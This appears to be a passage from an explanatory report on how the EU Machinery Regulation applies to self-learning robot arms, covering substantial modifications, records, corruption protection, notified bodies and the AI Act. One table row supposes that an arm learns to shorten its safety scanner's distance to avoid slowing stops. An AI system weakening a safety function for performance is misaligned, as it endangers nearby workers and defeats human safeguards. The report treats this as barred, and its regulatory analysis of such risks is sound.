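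The words "could lead" are also stricter than the guarantees in most research on safe exploration. SafeOpt and SOOPER allow a small probability of breaking a limit, while Annex III doesn't specify an acceptable probability. It does define risk as a combination of probability and severity, and where current technology doesn't allow full compliance, it requires the machine to come as close as possible. An engineer still can't tell from the text whether 99 percent confidence is enough. A fixed speed cap in a separate controller is probably easier to defend than a learned confidence bound, because the cap works whatever the arm has learned.

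The rules on stopping are more flexible. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements. This leaves room for the controlled stop that a humanoid needs.

### Which changes the arm may make

Suppose the manufacturer has assessed the arm for learning new grasps with parcels of up to 5 kilograms, below a fixed speed and inside a marked area. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

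| Change | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The arm learns a better grip or a shorter path within all its limits | Free | The manufacturer planned for this and assessed it |
| The arm learns a fast swing that sometimes throws a parcel | Barred | Objects the machine holds must not fall or fly out |
| The arm learns a shortcut across a walkway outside the marked area | Barred | It leaves the defined movement space |
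| The arm learns to shorten the scanner's distance because stops slow it down | Barred | It weakens a safety function |
| The warehouse installs software for 20-kilogram parcels, and the base now needs stronger anchoring | Probably a substantial modification | The change is unplanned and requires new measures for stability |

Article 3(16) defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that someone makes to a machine after it goes on sale or into use, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

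All of these conditions must hold, so a change can make a machine more dangerous without being a substantial modification. If new software makes the arm grip harder and the existing scanner still gives enough protection, the warehouse doesn't need a new assessment under this definition.

Under Article 18, anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment to show that the machine meets the requirements. Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who take on these duties after any modification that might affect compliance.

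Article 18 applies to a "natural or legal person", and a robot arm is neither. If the arm's own learning produces a dangerous change that nobody planned, it is unclear from the text who made the modification. It is more natural to ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the change or designed the control system to prevent it. A manufacturer that plans for learning avoids a new assessment after every update but has to deal with the foreseeable hazards before the sale.

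### Records and protection against tampering

The machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. In self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must also record data about their decisions and keep it for one year. Authorities can request these records to check compliance.

If a camera system fails to stop the arm for a person, its records should help investigators find out why. Those records may be much less useful if a learned grasp causes the arm to throw a parcel, because grasping is not a safety function. A careful manufacturer would also record each version of the grasping software.

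Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration. A nightly update to the grasping network probably counts as such a change. Investigators could tell from that evidence that the network had changed, but not necessarily what it had learned.

The section also requires manufacturers to identify the software and data critical for compliance and to protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. Connecting another device, even remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. For the arm, the critical data would include the speed cap, the boundaries of the marked area and the weights of any neural network that detects people. A store of site rules that learning cannot relax, like the one planned for CRAFT, would need the same protection if the robot relied on it for safety.

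Training data are a harder case. If the arm's person detector retrains on warehouse images, false labels could cause it to miss people in certain clothing. The wording is broad enough to include those images but doesn't mention training data.

Manufacturers' associations asked the EU to delay the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, when a wider cybersecurity law takes effect. They put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million per platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. In April 2026, the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

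### Which learning systems need an outside assessor

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. Part A of Annex I lists the products that always need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess them. The list includes self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, whether a company sells them separately or builds them into a machine.

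A robot arm would need assessment by a notified body if a camera system that keeps learning controlled when the arm must stop for a person. Learning faster grasps would not by itself require this assessment, as long as a conventional scanner and controller keep people safe.

When a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This keeps the assessment manageable but could miss a problem like the one with the stopping distance. A camera system might detect every person at 1.2 metres and still fail to protect them because the grasping software had made the arm too fast. The manufacturer of the complete arm would normally have to check the two together.

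According to the same sheets, a type-examination certificate, which confirms that a notified body has approved a design, is valid for at most five years. A system that learns every day could change a great deal in that time.

### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

Many neural networks learn only before they go on sale. Engineers train the network, freeze its weights and install it. The same input then always produces the same output. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether Part A covers a frozen network that detects people.

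Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does. It says the risk comes from learned behaviour, which can be complex and hard to predict even after learning stops. Intertek sells compliance services, so it would benefit from a broad interpretation, but the safety argument is reasonable because a frozen detector can still miss a person in unfamiliar clothing. The regulation also names uncertainty in risk assessment methods as one reason for putting a product in Part A, and freezing the weights doesn't remove that uncertainty.

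The narrow interpretation covers only systems that keep changing after installation. It fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" and the references in Annex III to a learning phase and an intended evolution. Part A also mentions self-evolving behaviour alongside machine learning, and "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if it described every trained network. On the wording alone, the narrow interpretation seems slightly stronger.

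The dispute may matter little for person detectors sold separately. These are also listed in Part B of Annex I, where a manufacturer can avoid a notified body only by following official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standard covers neural networks, the manufacturer needs a notified body under either interpretation. The dispute probably matters more for a frozen detector that a manufacturer builds into its own robot arm, because Part B may not apply there.

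It is also unclear how the Regulation treats networks that the manufacturer retrains every month and sends out as updates. Each version is frozen while the arm uses it, but the arm's behaviour still changes over the years.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), manufacturers' associations complained that the Regulation's wording is unclear, which affects how they design a machine's safety system. They asked for a delay of at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay and called the text clear enough. However, its statement treats machines that use AI for safety as equivalent to machines with self-evolving behaviour, and whether they are the same is the point in dispute. By March 2026, the associations had dropped their request on AI without giving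 a reason.

The Commission's guidance has not settled the question either. In November 2026, its expert group approved the first four chapters of a guide to the regulation, including one on protection against corruption. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide will not be binding, so a court could reach a different conclusion. Meanwhile, a manufacturer with a frozen safety network can reduce its legal risk by using a notified body anyway.

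### How the AI Act fits in after July 2026

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, and it would originally have applied directly to those in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this in July 2026 by moving machinery to a list of products that mainly follow their own sector's rules. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

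In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until these apply, Annex III's existing rules on learning remain the main ones for machinery.

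Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because workers could be injured or killed if safety-critical AI fails. The amendment does require protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act. Whether workers end up less protected depends on how the Commission writes the new requirements.

Those requirements may affect the grasping software. The amendment's introduction explains that a system used only to optimise performance has no safety function, but the AI Act's new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people. Software that can make an arm throw a parcel at someone might meet that definition.

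### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, lets a medical device company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. For AI software, the FDA's guidance asks the company to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

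A similar plan for the arm's person detector might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new warehouses. The plan could require the new version to detect every person in 3,000 independent test scenes. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to describe every change or its test in this way. This suits grasping software that may change many times a day within fixed limits. An FDA-style plan would suit a person detector better, because engineers retrain it only occasionally and a worse version could injure someone. Under a comparable rule in the AI Act, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Commission doesn't have to carry that rule over to machinery.
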